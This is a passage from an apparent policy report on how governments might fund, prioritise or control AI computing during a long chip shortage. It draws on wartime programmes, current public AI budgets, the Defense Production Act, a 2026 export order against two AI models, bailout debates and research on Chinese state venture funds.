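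Companies can react to public money by paying the same scientists more, which raises spending without adding research. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that US federal research budgets had raised scientists' and engineers' pay considerably. Moretti and colleagues found that research employment rose too, so higher pay does not explain their whole result.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied a much larger shock in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities for work on radar, medicines and other technologies. Gross and Sampat compared technology fields within each county by the share of their wartime patents that the office had funded. The places and fields with more wartime funding produced more patents after the war, until at least the 1970s. They also gained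 more high-tech companies and jobs.

Public research money does not always work so well. In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, Morris (2017) judges the government's rubber research from 1942 to 1956 a failure and concludes that competition would have produced more innovation. Solo's explanation is that the programme's patent arrangements discouraged progress while the government owned the industry and private companies ran it. A company that must share its inventions with competitors has less reason to look for them.

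A chip drought would also differ from the conditions in these studies. The industries that Moretti and colleagues studied could hire more researchers and buy more equipment, but in a drought, a defence ministry that rented 10,000 chips for its own research would leave 10,000 fewer for everyone else. Public money could still encourage private research into chipmaking or more efficient software, but large public training runs would probably displace private ones.

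### Do AI chips meet the conditions?

An urgent need justified the rubber and vaccine programmes. Field argues that rubber shortages probably made an Allied invasion of France impossible in 1943. In 1944 the army took tyres from vehicles at home and shipped them to Europe. Unlike tyres and vaccines, AI chips are not used up for at least several years, so a government could meet an urgent military need by renting or taking over some of the chips already installed, without buying new ones. Losing Taiwan would also cut off many chips for cars, hospitals and weapons, and a government might well give priority to plants that make those.

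Companies know how to make AI chips, but new plants could still produce fewer than planned. American chemists understood butadiene in 1940, but nobody had tested Standard's process for making it from oil at full scale, and the first oil-based plants produced less than planned. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips, so a government would not be funding unproven technology as it did with vaccines. But the companies would still have to adapt other companies' designs and get good yields from new plants.

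The government would probably find willing contractors more easily for chips than it did for synthetic fuels. Oil companies already had a cheaper product to sell, whereas Samsung, Intel and Micron depend on chip sales and want more customers. Like Standard in 1939, they would hesitate mainly because they might have no buyers later. But the hyperscalers could afford to guarantee purchases themselves. American vaccine and rubber companies had no private customers that rich, so the government faces more competition as a funder of chips than it did as a funder of vaccines and rubber.

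The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether the shortage would last. If an earthquake damaged plants that could be repaired in two years, a government would have little reason to finance a fab that takes three years to build. It would have a strong reason if Taiwan's plants were destroyed. A blockade falls between these cases because it could end at any time, and that uncertainty makes public guarantees useful.

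### Could fabs go up as fast as rubber plants?

The rubber plants took about one to two years to build once the government decided to pay for them. In September 1940, officials had expected construction to take 18 months. According to Field's timeline, the first large butadiene plant opened in February 1943, 13 months after the target rose to 400,000 tons, while the three largest oil-based plants did not open until 1944. Workers began building the rubber units at one West Virginia site in August 1942. The units started up seven months later, after nearly 7,000 people had worked 12-hour shifts seven days a week.

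The fastest plants made butadiene from alcohol, a method the original planners had left out. Distillers could supply the alcohol by switching from whiskey. This method cost more than using oil would in peacetime, but it needed less equipment and simpler engineering. By June 1944 the alcohol plants had produced 76% of the country's butadiene. One of them, rated at 80,000 tons a year, made about 151,000 tons in its first 17 months, a third more than its rating. An oil-based plant rated at 100,000 tons a year made only 18,000 tons in its first five months, less than half its rated output for that period.

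New fabs take longer, even with generous public support. TSMC began building its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022 and started mass production there about 32 months later, at the end of 2024, even though crews worked around the clock and the plant makes older types of chip. Its first Arizona plant, which makes more advanced chips, took more than three years. TSMC could buy machines for both plants from a supply chain that was working normally.

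Wartime urgency could shorten some of these delays. A government could waive permits, pay for extra shifts and put chipmakers first in line for steel and electrical equipment. It could not quickly increase the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, because ASML makes only a few dozen a year. It also could not do much to speed up learning, because an advanced wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab, and engineers may wait that long to find out whether a change has worked.

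A government that needs chips quickly might do better to copy the alcohol plants and accept an older, simpler product. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 with its 7-nanometre process, which did not need extreme-ultraviolet machines, and customers were still paying rising rents for that chip in 2026. Fabs for chips of that generation would depend less on scarce equipment. The chips would do less computing per unit of electricity, and they would still need high-bandwidth memory and packaging. Even so, building such a fab in two to three years seems possible, compared with three to four for a leading-edge one.

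## Could governments replace private AI funding?

During a long chip shortage, a government could pay for new fabs, claim a larger share of the world's chips, or keep AI companies solvent until supply recovered. Only new fabs would increase supply, and they would take years to open.

The cost of restoring chip supply would depend on what was missing. Akimitsu finds that mineral refining is much more geographically concentrated than mineral reserves. Gallium, for example, is found in trace amounts in common aluminium ores, but China dominates production because it built the plants to extract it. Other governments could pay for their own plants. A shortage caused by a missing metal would therefore be much cheaper to end than one caused by the loss of TSMC's fabs.

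The cost of keeping companies solvent would depend on their lenders. The neocloud that has spent its whole $10 billion loan and received a third of its chips is $0.2 billion a year short of its interest payments. If the lender postponed all repayment of principal, a government could keep the company solvent for two years for $0.4 billion. If the lender insisted on full repayment over six years, the same two years would cost about $3 billion. A government would therefore have good reason to press lenders to postpone repayment before offering any money itself.

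### Buyer, guarantor, shareholder, allocator, operator

Governments already play five roles in AI, and only some of them involve paying for it.

| Role | What the government does | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Pays for chips or computing time | The European Union plans to buy time in new AI data centres |
| Guarantor | Promises to repay lenders if a borrower cannot | South Korea guarantees the bonds behind half of its National Growth Fund |
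| Shareholder | Owns part of a company | The United States owns a stake in Intel |
| Allocator | Decides who gets scarce chips, computing time or models | The US Commerce Department chose who could use an Anthropic model in June 2026 |
| Operator | Runs the computers | US national laboratories run AI supercomputers |

The European plan is the clearest case of a state acting as a buyer. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) announces that the EU's supercomputing body is inviting groups of companies and public bodies to build and run up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. The EU and its member states would be the "anchor customer", and their steady payments would make it safer for private investors to finance the rest. In a chip shortage, though, a promise to buy computing time would do little to help a data centre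 that couldn't get chips.

The US government's stake in Intel shows that a government can become a shareholder without adding much money. In August 2025 it agreed to put $8.9 billion into Intel for about 10% of the company's shares, but it had already promised most of that money. Grants that Intel had won but not yet received made up $5.7 billion, and the other $3.2 billion came from a defence chip programme.

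AI developers might raise even less public money from government stakes. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then raised the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth almost $90 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading, but Anthropic would receive no cash for shares it gave away.

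Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want a kind of insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of an AI developer would lose money if the developer failed, so it would have one more reason to help if private funding ran short.

Governments rely on private companies even when they operate AI computers themselves. The DOE Office of Science's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists three new AI supercomputers that the US Energy Department is building with suppliers, one with AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia. When the department announced such partnerships in 2025, an official said the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power.

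### Money announced and money spent

The public programs outside China and Russia look much smaller once money announced is separated from money awarded or paid.

| Program | Announced or requested | Awarded or paid | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | $320 million in early awards | No single end date |
| US Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion requested | Nothing before fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2027 |
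| US stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | $5.7 billion by the end of August 2025 | One purchase |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | Nothing until the EU selects the builders | Mostly from 2028 |
| Japan's AI and chip plan | ¥10 trillion or more (about $65 billion) | About ¥1.7 trillion approved for the chipmaker Rapidus by April 2025 | To fiscal 2030 |
| South Korea's National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won (about $105 billion), a third of it for AI and chips | Launched in December 2025 | Five years |

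The Genesis Mission is a US programme to use AI for scientific research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 278 selected projects, on subjects from childhood cancer to nuclear materials, and commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. The agencies are contributing data and research facilities as well as grants, so only part of the $5 billion is cash that could pay for computing. One of the programme's research challenges is to develop better chips and ways of making them, but this research is unlikely to produce many chips within two years.

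Much of the money for the Genesis Mission isn't new. According to the Institute for Progress' *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the first $614 million, which covers the early awards and a further call for applications, came from the Department of Energy's regular budget. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum* asks Congress for $1.2 billion to support several AI supercomputers. But FedScoop reports that the same budget would cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion. That cut of about $1.1 billion is nearly as much as the new AI office would receive. Liu (2026) notes in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that cuts at the agencies leading the work could undermine the mission's goals.

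Many groups want to build AI gigafactories in Europe, but public funding is slow. The European Commission's *AI gigafactories* (2026) lists 77 informal proposals for 60 sites. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), €10 billion of EU and national money should attract €20 billion of private investment. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that projects in one of the two categories can each get up to €200 million from the EU at first and €800 million more when they expand.

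In November the deadline for the other category moved to February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures. If the EU selects the winners soon afterwards, the data centres should open in the second half of 2028.

Japan and South Korea spend a larger share of their funding on chipmaking. Japan is paying much of the cost of Rapidus, a new company that is trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, and has subsidised TSMC's plants in Kumamoto. South Korea's fund can lend to the country's memory-chip makers or buy shares in AI companies. Of the programs in the table, these come closest to what a government would need to do in a long chip shortage.

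The Gulf states have no comparable AI budget, but they own some of the largest investment funds in the world. Abu Dhabi's MGX invests in American AI developers, and in October 2025 it joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a $40 billion agreement to buy Aligned Data Centers. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and develops AI models. These are state funds, but their managers also want a return. During a long chip shortage, they might buy shares in struggling AI companies at low prices, as a private investor would, or they might wait.

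### How far would a public budget go in a drought?

By a generous estimate, the American, European, Japanese and South Korean programs total about $24 billion a year. This estimate counts the Genesis Mission's full $5 billion in a single year, spreads the European money over five years and Japan's over seven, and includes only the AI and chip portion of the South Korean fund. At their planned pace for 2026, the four largest hyperscalers would spend the programs' annual total in about 12 days.

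A single private guarantee could exceed ten years of these budgets. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering the guarantee for a campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion in chip financing.

A drought would change the comparison because there would be far fewer chips to buy. The table applies the drought example for company budgets to the four hyperscalers, with 90% fewer chips at triple the price. It assumes that these companies are the only private buyers and normally spend 60% of a $730 billion budget on chips.

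| | Normal supply | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all chips for sale | $438 billion | $131 billion |
| Share that $24 billion would buy | 5.5% | 18% |
| The same chips as a share of normal supply | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Cost of buying half the chips for sale | $219 billion | $66 billion |

The governments' share of new chips more than triples, but they get only a third as many chips for their money. Buying half of all new chips would cost $66 billion, a little less than 1% of what the US government spends in a year. It would probably cost more in practice, because the hyperscalers could use some of their unspent money to outbid the government.

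If chip deliveries fell to a tenth of last year's level, they would add about 7% to installed computing power in a year. A government that bought half of those chips would gain only about 3.5% of the installed total. To control a large amount of computing power during the shortage, it would have to use chips that companies had already installed.

Governments could rent AI chips. At the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, the $1.2 billion that the US Energy Department requested would rent 50,000 H100s for a year. If rents tripled, the same money would rent fewer than 17,000. A government with a small budget and strong legal powers could do better by ordering companies to serve it first.

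### Legal powers that need little money

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful American law for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains its main powers. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fill them before other orders when this helps national defence. The government still pays for what it receives, but it doesn't have to outbid other customers. Title III covers loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies that help companies expand production.

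A priority order changes who gets chips first, but not how many chips there are. Title I covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably also order computing time on chips that a cloud company has already installed. American orders would apply to Nvidia, Micron and the hyperscalers, but not to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are better placed to decide who gets new processors, memory and chipmaking machines.

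To control a material's distribution in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. AI chips would probably pass that test in a long shortage. A House bill to extend the act to 2031 would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The President could easily declare an emergency in a war over Taiwan. The limit would matter more if an earthquake abroad or a trade dispute caused the shortage.

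Title III depends on money from Congress. Since fiscal 2020, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone. The largest items the Congressional Research Service describes are for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. Outside an emergency, purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortage also require an act of Congress, and $50 million is 0.25% of the cost of a $20 billion fab.

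Presidents have used the Defense Production Act for very different purposes, which suggests they would also use it for AI chips. In March 2026 the Trump administration gave the Energy Department power over energy contracts, and it then declared gas, coal and grid equipment essential to defence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. In October it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that experts doubted this would lower fuel prices much.

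Congress could let the powers lapse at a bad time. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026, barely a week before the refinery announcement. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

Requisition, in which a government takes property and compensates the owner, would be harder. The original Defense Production Act allowed it, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires fair payment for seized property, so taking chips at shortage prices would be expensive. Priority orders for computing time would give the government much of the same benefit without requiring it to own a data centre.

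### How two AI models disappeared in June 2026

Export controls gave the US government power over two leading AI models without any public funding. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

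*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could give users a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

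Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally new. The department issued it as a letter to a single company, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its advisory opinions had said for years that remote access to software was not one. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

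On 26 June the department allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, so it was deciding who could use the model. It lifted the remaining restrictions on both models four days later, less than three weeks after the original order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

An executive order earlier that month had ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive created exactly the kind of approval system the order had ruled out. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". Another developer gave its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, though no law required it to.

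The Commerce Department's export order stopped Anthropic from selling two products, which is strong evidence that a government can control AI without paying for it. It is much weaker evidence that a government could run AI development this way, because an export order can't make a company build a data centre or train a better model.

Such orders may even drive away private money. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if Washington could cut them off. At the same time, the administration was offering companies in its AI export programme faster licences and priority access to federal credit. A long chip shortage would give officials more reasons to intervene, and investors would have to weigh the risk of the government deciding how a company used its chips.

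### The dispute over a federal backstop

A backstop is a government promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private financing fails. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused an uproar on 5 November 2025 when she said that a federal backstop could help attract investment in data centres. She quickly withdrew the remark. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025) reports that Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. Sacks said there would be "no federal bailout for AI".

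Unnamed officials then told Bloomberg Government that the administration had no plans to consider an AI backstop (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren still asked the White House about possible support in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She pointed out that OpenAI had been pressing for wider tax incentives and loan guarantees for AI companies. In a second letter, released by her office (2026), she accused the company of keeping its profits private while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures.

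In his post, Altman made one exception that would matter in a chip shortage. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States, which he saw as different from guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. They do differ, because a guarantee for a factory helps produce chips that any company or government agency can buy, while a guarantee for a data centre without chips mainly protects its lenders.

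Sacks had also argued that the United States had at least five leading AI developers, so others would replace one that failed. This is a good argument against rescuing a single badly run company, but it is weaker in a chip shortage, which would hit every developer at once. Even then, a stronger rival could take over a failed developer's chips.

Since then, officials have talked more about owning AI companies than about guaranteeing their debts. Trump called a public partnership with them "a beautiful thing" in June 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not become a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Bessent was talking about responsibility for harm caused by AI, so his statement doesn't show what the Treasury would do in a financial crisis, but it suggests that officials are wary of letting companies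 pass their risks to the public.

### Would a government rescue AI companies?

National security is the best reason for a rescue. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI models, and the June order shows that officials consider the most capable ones important enough to control. But the government could protect its own access through priority orders or by renting chips, without rescuing every developer.

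Rivalry with China strengthens the case for government funding, although a worldwide chip shortage would affect Chinese companies too. If the shortage were caused by the loss of Taiwan, however, fabs on the Chinese mainland might keep working, and China could gain ground even with older chips. That would be a strong argument for paying Intel, Samsung and Micron to produce more in the United States, but not for keeping an AI developer in business, which would do nothing to close a gap in chip production.

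Ordinary savers also have money at stake, through pension funds that own shares in the large technology companies and, for some households, through life insurance. Dayen (2026) explains in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that many private credit firms belong to groups that also own life insurers, which hold some of the firms' loans. If such an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, which Dayen sees as a bailout that already exists in law. These funds protect savers, but they would not pay a neocloud's electricity bill or keep its data centres running.

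Public debt is a serious obstacle to replacing all private AI spending, but a small one to a limited programme. The US deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. Taking on the four hyperscalers' planned spending would increase it by about 40%, while buying half the chips for sale during a shortage would increase it by less than 4%.

Political hostility might be harder to overcome. Voters backed limits on data centres in the November 2026 elections, and Lichtenberg describes growing anger at AI companies among Trump's supporters. On the left, *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue the industry. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (Sherer) urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for help.

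These critics are thinking of a burst bubble, where companies would have caused their own problems. Voters might be more forgiving if an earthquake or a war had stopped chip deliveries, but they would still ask why hyperscalers with unspent chip money couldn't rescue struggling neoclouds and developers instead of the government. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, adds that technology has no equivalent of a too-big-to-fail bank, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

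If the government did help, Congress would probably attach conditions. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) notes that the United States subsidised railroads in the 19th century without setting clear rules for their behaviour, so the public took the risks while the owners kept the rewards. It concludes that publicly supported infrastructure should be open to all users on fair terms. An AI company with a public guarantee might therefore have to rent some of its chips to rivals and universities.

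The US government is more likely to support chip factories, savers and its own access to computing power than to support AI developers as a group. A developer that supplied important military systems might be an exception, especially if no rival could quickly take over its contracts.

### Which countries could pay on their own?

The Ohio campus gives a rough measure of what a government would have to pay to match a leading private developer. The debt and the chip financing under discussion totaled $600 billion, or $120 billion a year over five years. The table compares that sum with recent government budgets, which differ somewhat in what they cover.

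| Government | Approximate yearly budget | $120 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | $7 trillion | 2% |
| China | $4.1 trillion | 3% |
| United Kingdom | $1.8 trillion | 7% |
| Japan | $0.8 trillion | 15% |
| South Korea | $0.5 trillion | 24% |
| EU institutions | $0.2 trillion | More than half |

Only the United States and China could pay for a program of this size on their own without cutting deeply into other spending. EU members are rich enough as a group, but they would have to agree on much larger joint budgets, and they have already needed extra time to commit their share of €10 billion. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea could finance smaller national models or help private companies, but probably not a whole frontier developer for several years.

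The largest funds in Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi together hold more than $2 trillion of assets, so they could pay $120 billion a year for some time by selling other investments. But they depend on American permission to buy the best chips and on foreign companies to build and use them. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 also showed how easily a war can disrupt the exports that fund them.

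In a long shortage, where installed chips are and who owns them would matter more than any of these budgets. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a large sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The US government could therefore support a leading AI program with chips already in the country, most of which are privately owned. China could do the same on a smaller scale and make more chips in its own fabs.

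Most other governments would have to rent computing power abroad, and the owners' home countries might restrict the supply. South Korea would be better placed than its budget suggests. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips, about 50,000 of them for the government. TSMC might be unable to make those chips during a shortage, but if other fabs were still producing processors, South Korea could trade memory chips for a share of their output.

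## Would state funding change the goals and pace of AI development?

A government that paid for AI during a chip shortage, or ordered companies to serve it first, would gain influence over how developers used the chips they had. Its goals would differ from those of shareholders, and it might wait longer for results. It is less clear whether it would also slow the race between developers, because governments have rivals too.

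### What each funder rewards

| Funder | What it rewards | When it judges results |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders in a listed company | Revenue, market share and a rising share price | Every quarter |
| Venture fund | A profitable sale or stock-market listing | Usually within about ten years |
| Sovereign fund | Investment returns, and often new industries at home | Over decades, unless the treasury needs the money |
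| Elected government | Jobs, public services and national prestige | At each budget and election |
| Defence ministry | An advantage over rival armed forces | Each year, for as long as the threat lasts |
| Security service of an authoritarian state | Domestic control | Whenever it fears unrest |

These aims normally overlap, since a private developer will build military or medical software if a customer pays for it. But when the number of chips is fixed, a new goal displaces an old one. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for training and experiments and 40% for serving customers. If a defence ministry orders 20% of the total for its own work, the developer must cut the share for training and experiments by a third (from 60% to 40%) or the share for serving customers by half (from 40% to 20%).

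Public money can also change what companies know how to build. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) puts Chinese government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same economists, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition systems after political unrest, and that unrest then declined. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for commercial customers, so spending on domestic control also sped up commercial AI.

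### Are governments more patient than shareholders?

Sovereign funds come closest to having the patience that supporters of public funding often assume states have and markets lack. Norway's oil fund has no debts to repay, and the government normally spends only its expected return, about 3% a year. But that fund spreads its money over thousands of companies and doesn't try to build an industry. Funds that do build industries depend more on their governments' finances. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, for example, is financing a desert city called The Line. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi officials had cut the number of people they expected to live there by 2030 from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000.

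Most public money comes from annual budgets. The Apollo programme, which took American astronauts to the Moon, had a clear goal, a deadline and wide political support. Even so, according to NASA's records, its funding peaked three years before the first landing, without adjusting for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Money for Apollo | Stage of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $0.2 billion | First year after President Kennedy set the goal |
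| 1964 | $2.3 billion | Development of the rocket and spacecraft |
| 1966 | $3.0 billion | Peak of spending |
| 1969 | $2.0 billion | First flight around the Moon |
| 1970 | $1.7 billion | First landing |
| 1972 | $0.6 billion | Two further landings |
| 1973 | $0.1 billion | Last landing |

Some of the fall happened because NASA had finished developing the rocket. But NASA also cancelled three planned landings in 1970. Its share of all federal spending dropped from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975. Kennedy had told NASA's administrator in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and wanted to beat the Soviet Union, so the main reason for the spending was gone once the United States had won.

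A government can fund a programme for decades if the threat behind it lasts. The United States has paid for its nuclear weapons laboratories since the 1940s, through many changes of president. An AI programme that voters saw as a response to China might have similarly lasting support, while one meant to make public services cheaper would have to compete with hospitals and schools for money every year. Funding would also have to survive at least one House election before a new leading-edge fab opened.

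Some private owners will also wait years for a profit. Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind reported its first annual profit for 2020. Google could cover the losses with income from search advertising. In a chip shortage, a hyperscaler with a profitable older business might well outlast a public programme that depended on a yearly funding vote, though a start-up that needed new investors would not.

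### When a funder cannot stop paying

Funders can also be too patient. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned companies in socialist economies and noticed that they rarely went bankrupt, because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. He called this a soft budget constraint. A company has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income or close.

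A government can end up with a soft constraint even if it makes a sensible decision at every step. Suppose it spends $10 billion on an AI project that should bring $15 billion of benefits. The project runs late, and finishing it would now cost another $6 billion and bring only $8 billion of benefits. The first $10 billion is gone either way, so finishing brings a gain of $2 billion and stopping brings nothing. The government pays, spending $16 billion in total for $8 billion of benefits. If the managers had known from the start that it would refuse to pay more, they might never have proposed such a doubtful project.

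Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin formalised this argument in 1995. They showed that a borrower with many separate lenders faces a harder budget constraint, because a rescue is more difficult to arrange. But they also found that such lenders may refuse to finance slow projects that would have been worthwhile. A long chip shortage would produce many such projects.

Kornai also observed that companies with soft budget constraints want more inputs than they need and hoard them, because high prices do little to deter a buyer who expects a rescue. State-funded AI projects might likewise hoard chips they used only part of the time while hospitals or start-ups went without. A government planning to fund AI in a shortage would have reason to measure how fully each project used its chips.

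Governments sometimes stop paying. Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation years before its promised end date. In 2020, local officials in Wuhan took over HSMC, a failing chip company whose investors had announced plans for a 128 billion yuan factory, and they dismissed its staff the following year. Private funders can also have trouble stopping. Nvidia has considered guaranteeing the debts of OpenAI, one of its largest customers. A supplier that could lose future orders has much the same reason to keep paying as a ministry that has already spent billions.

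### What Chinese government venture funds bought

The largest body of evidence on how a state chooses AI companies comes from China. Its national and local governments run venture funds that buy shares in young companies. A government agency is usually in charge of the fund and can veto its investments. Beraja and colleagues collected data on 1,863 of these funds, which had $912 billion of capital across all industries by mid-2023.

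Much of the money was hard to trace, because 73% of it went first into other funds. The economists used company registrations to follow it through up to four layers of ownership, and linked more than 90% to businesses that made a product or provided a service. They then searched the registered descriptions of 80 million companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics", and found about 1.4 million AI companies. Between 2000 and 2023, government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 of these, an average of $19 million each. The economists measured results by counting the software products that each company had registered.

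State money differed from private money more by region than by industry. AI companies received 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of the private funds', and four of the top five industries by investment were the same for both. Private funds had their headquarters mainly in the rich coastal regions, while government funds were spread more evenly and had a larger presence in poor provinces.

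Before the investment, the companies that private funds chose had produced three times as much software as those that government funds chose. After it, the government-backed companies increased their output by around 500% by the end of 2023. They grew faster than the privately backed companies, partly because they started from a lower base, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total.

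Public money also seems to have attracted private money. Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both, 71% got government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when government money had reached it through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that investors valued the government's choice as a signal of which companies would suit future policy.

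The pattern in the study doesn't prove that public money caused the growth. Government funds may have chosen companies that would have grown anyway, and private investors may have followed because political connections are profitable. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their quality. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on the study, adds that nobody yet knows whether the innovation was worth the cost.

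More recent work supports the finding that public and private funds have overlapping aims. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) finds that both invest in broadly similar industries, with public funds tilted towards manufacturing. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* describes three groups with different aims inside the same funds: private investors who want profits, a central government with geopolitical ambitions, and local leaders who want promotion. A fund that serves all three may not follow a national AI strategy closely.

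These funds were also not especially patient investors as a group. Local governments created an average of 238 a year from 2013 to 2018 but only 115 a year after that, a drop that Beraja and colleagues attribute to a slower economy and stricter rules. The funds get much of their capital from taxes and land sales, so they have less to invest in a slump, when private money is also scarce. An investment of $19 million would help a small software company survive a chip shortage but would make almost no difference to a leading AI developer.

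### How companies could race on a fixed number of chips

In a commercial race, companies speed up AI development because they fear losing customers, investors or staff to a rival. A chip shortage would stop them from outbuilding each other, but they could still compete to get more from their chips through better software.

People who can find such improvements would become more valuable. In June 2025, when companies could still buy chips, Altman said that Meta had already offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Developers would also try to keep customers through long contracts and compete for places in the queue for the first new chips.

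A model by the economist Gordon Tullock gives an idea of how hard they would try. Several equally matched rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. With n rivals, each spends

V × (n − 1) ÷ n².

If the first chips after a shortage would bring the winner $10 billion of extra profit, two companies competing for them would spend $2.5 billion each. Five would spend $1.6 billion each, or $8 billion in total. Spending depends on the number of rivals and the value of winning, so a chip shortage reduces racing only if it lowers that value.

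A chip shortage could give companies racing each other more reason to cut safety testing. A company that is adding chips can use some for safety tests without taking any from other work. In a shortage, chips used to check a model for dangerous behaviour have to be taken from work that earns money, so a company short of cash would be tempted to check less.

### The case for public control as a brake

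A government that took charge of AI development could remove investors' demands altogether. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) calls the present race for market share and investors' cash a recipe for the worst outcomes. A public laboratory has no share price to defend and can delay a model for a year without losing customers. If one such laboratory replaced five competing companies, it would have no domestic rivals in Tullock's model.

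Governments can also make agreements that companies can't. Competition law limits what rival companies may promise each other, and no company can sign a treaty. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences even though each regarded the other as its main enemy.

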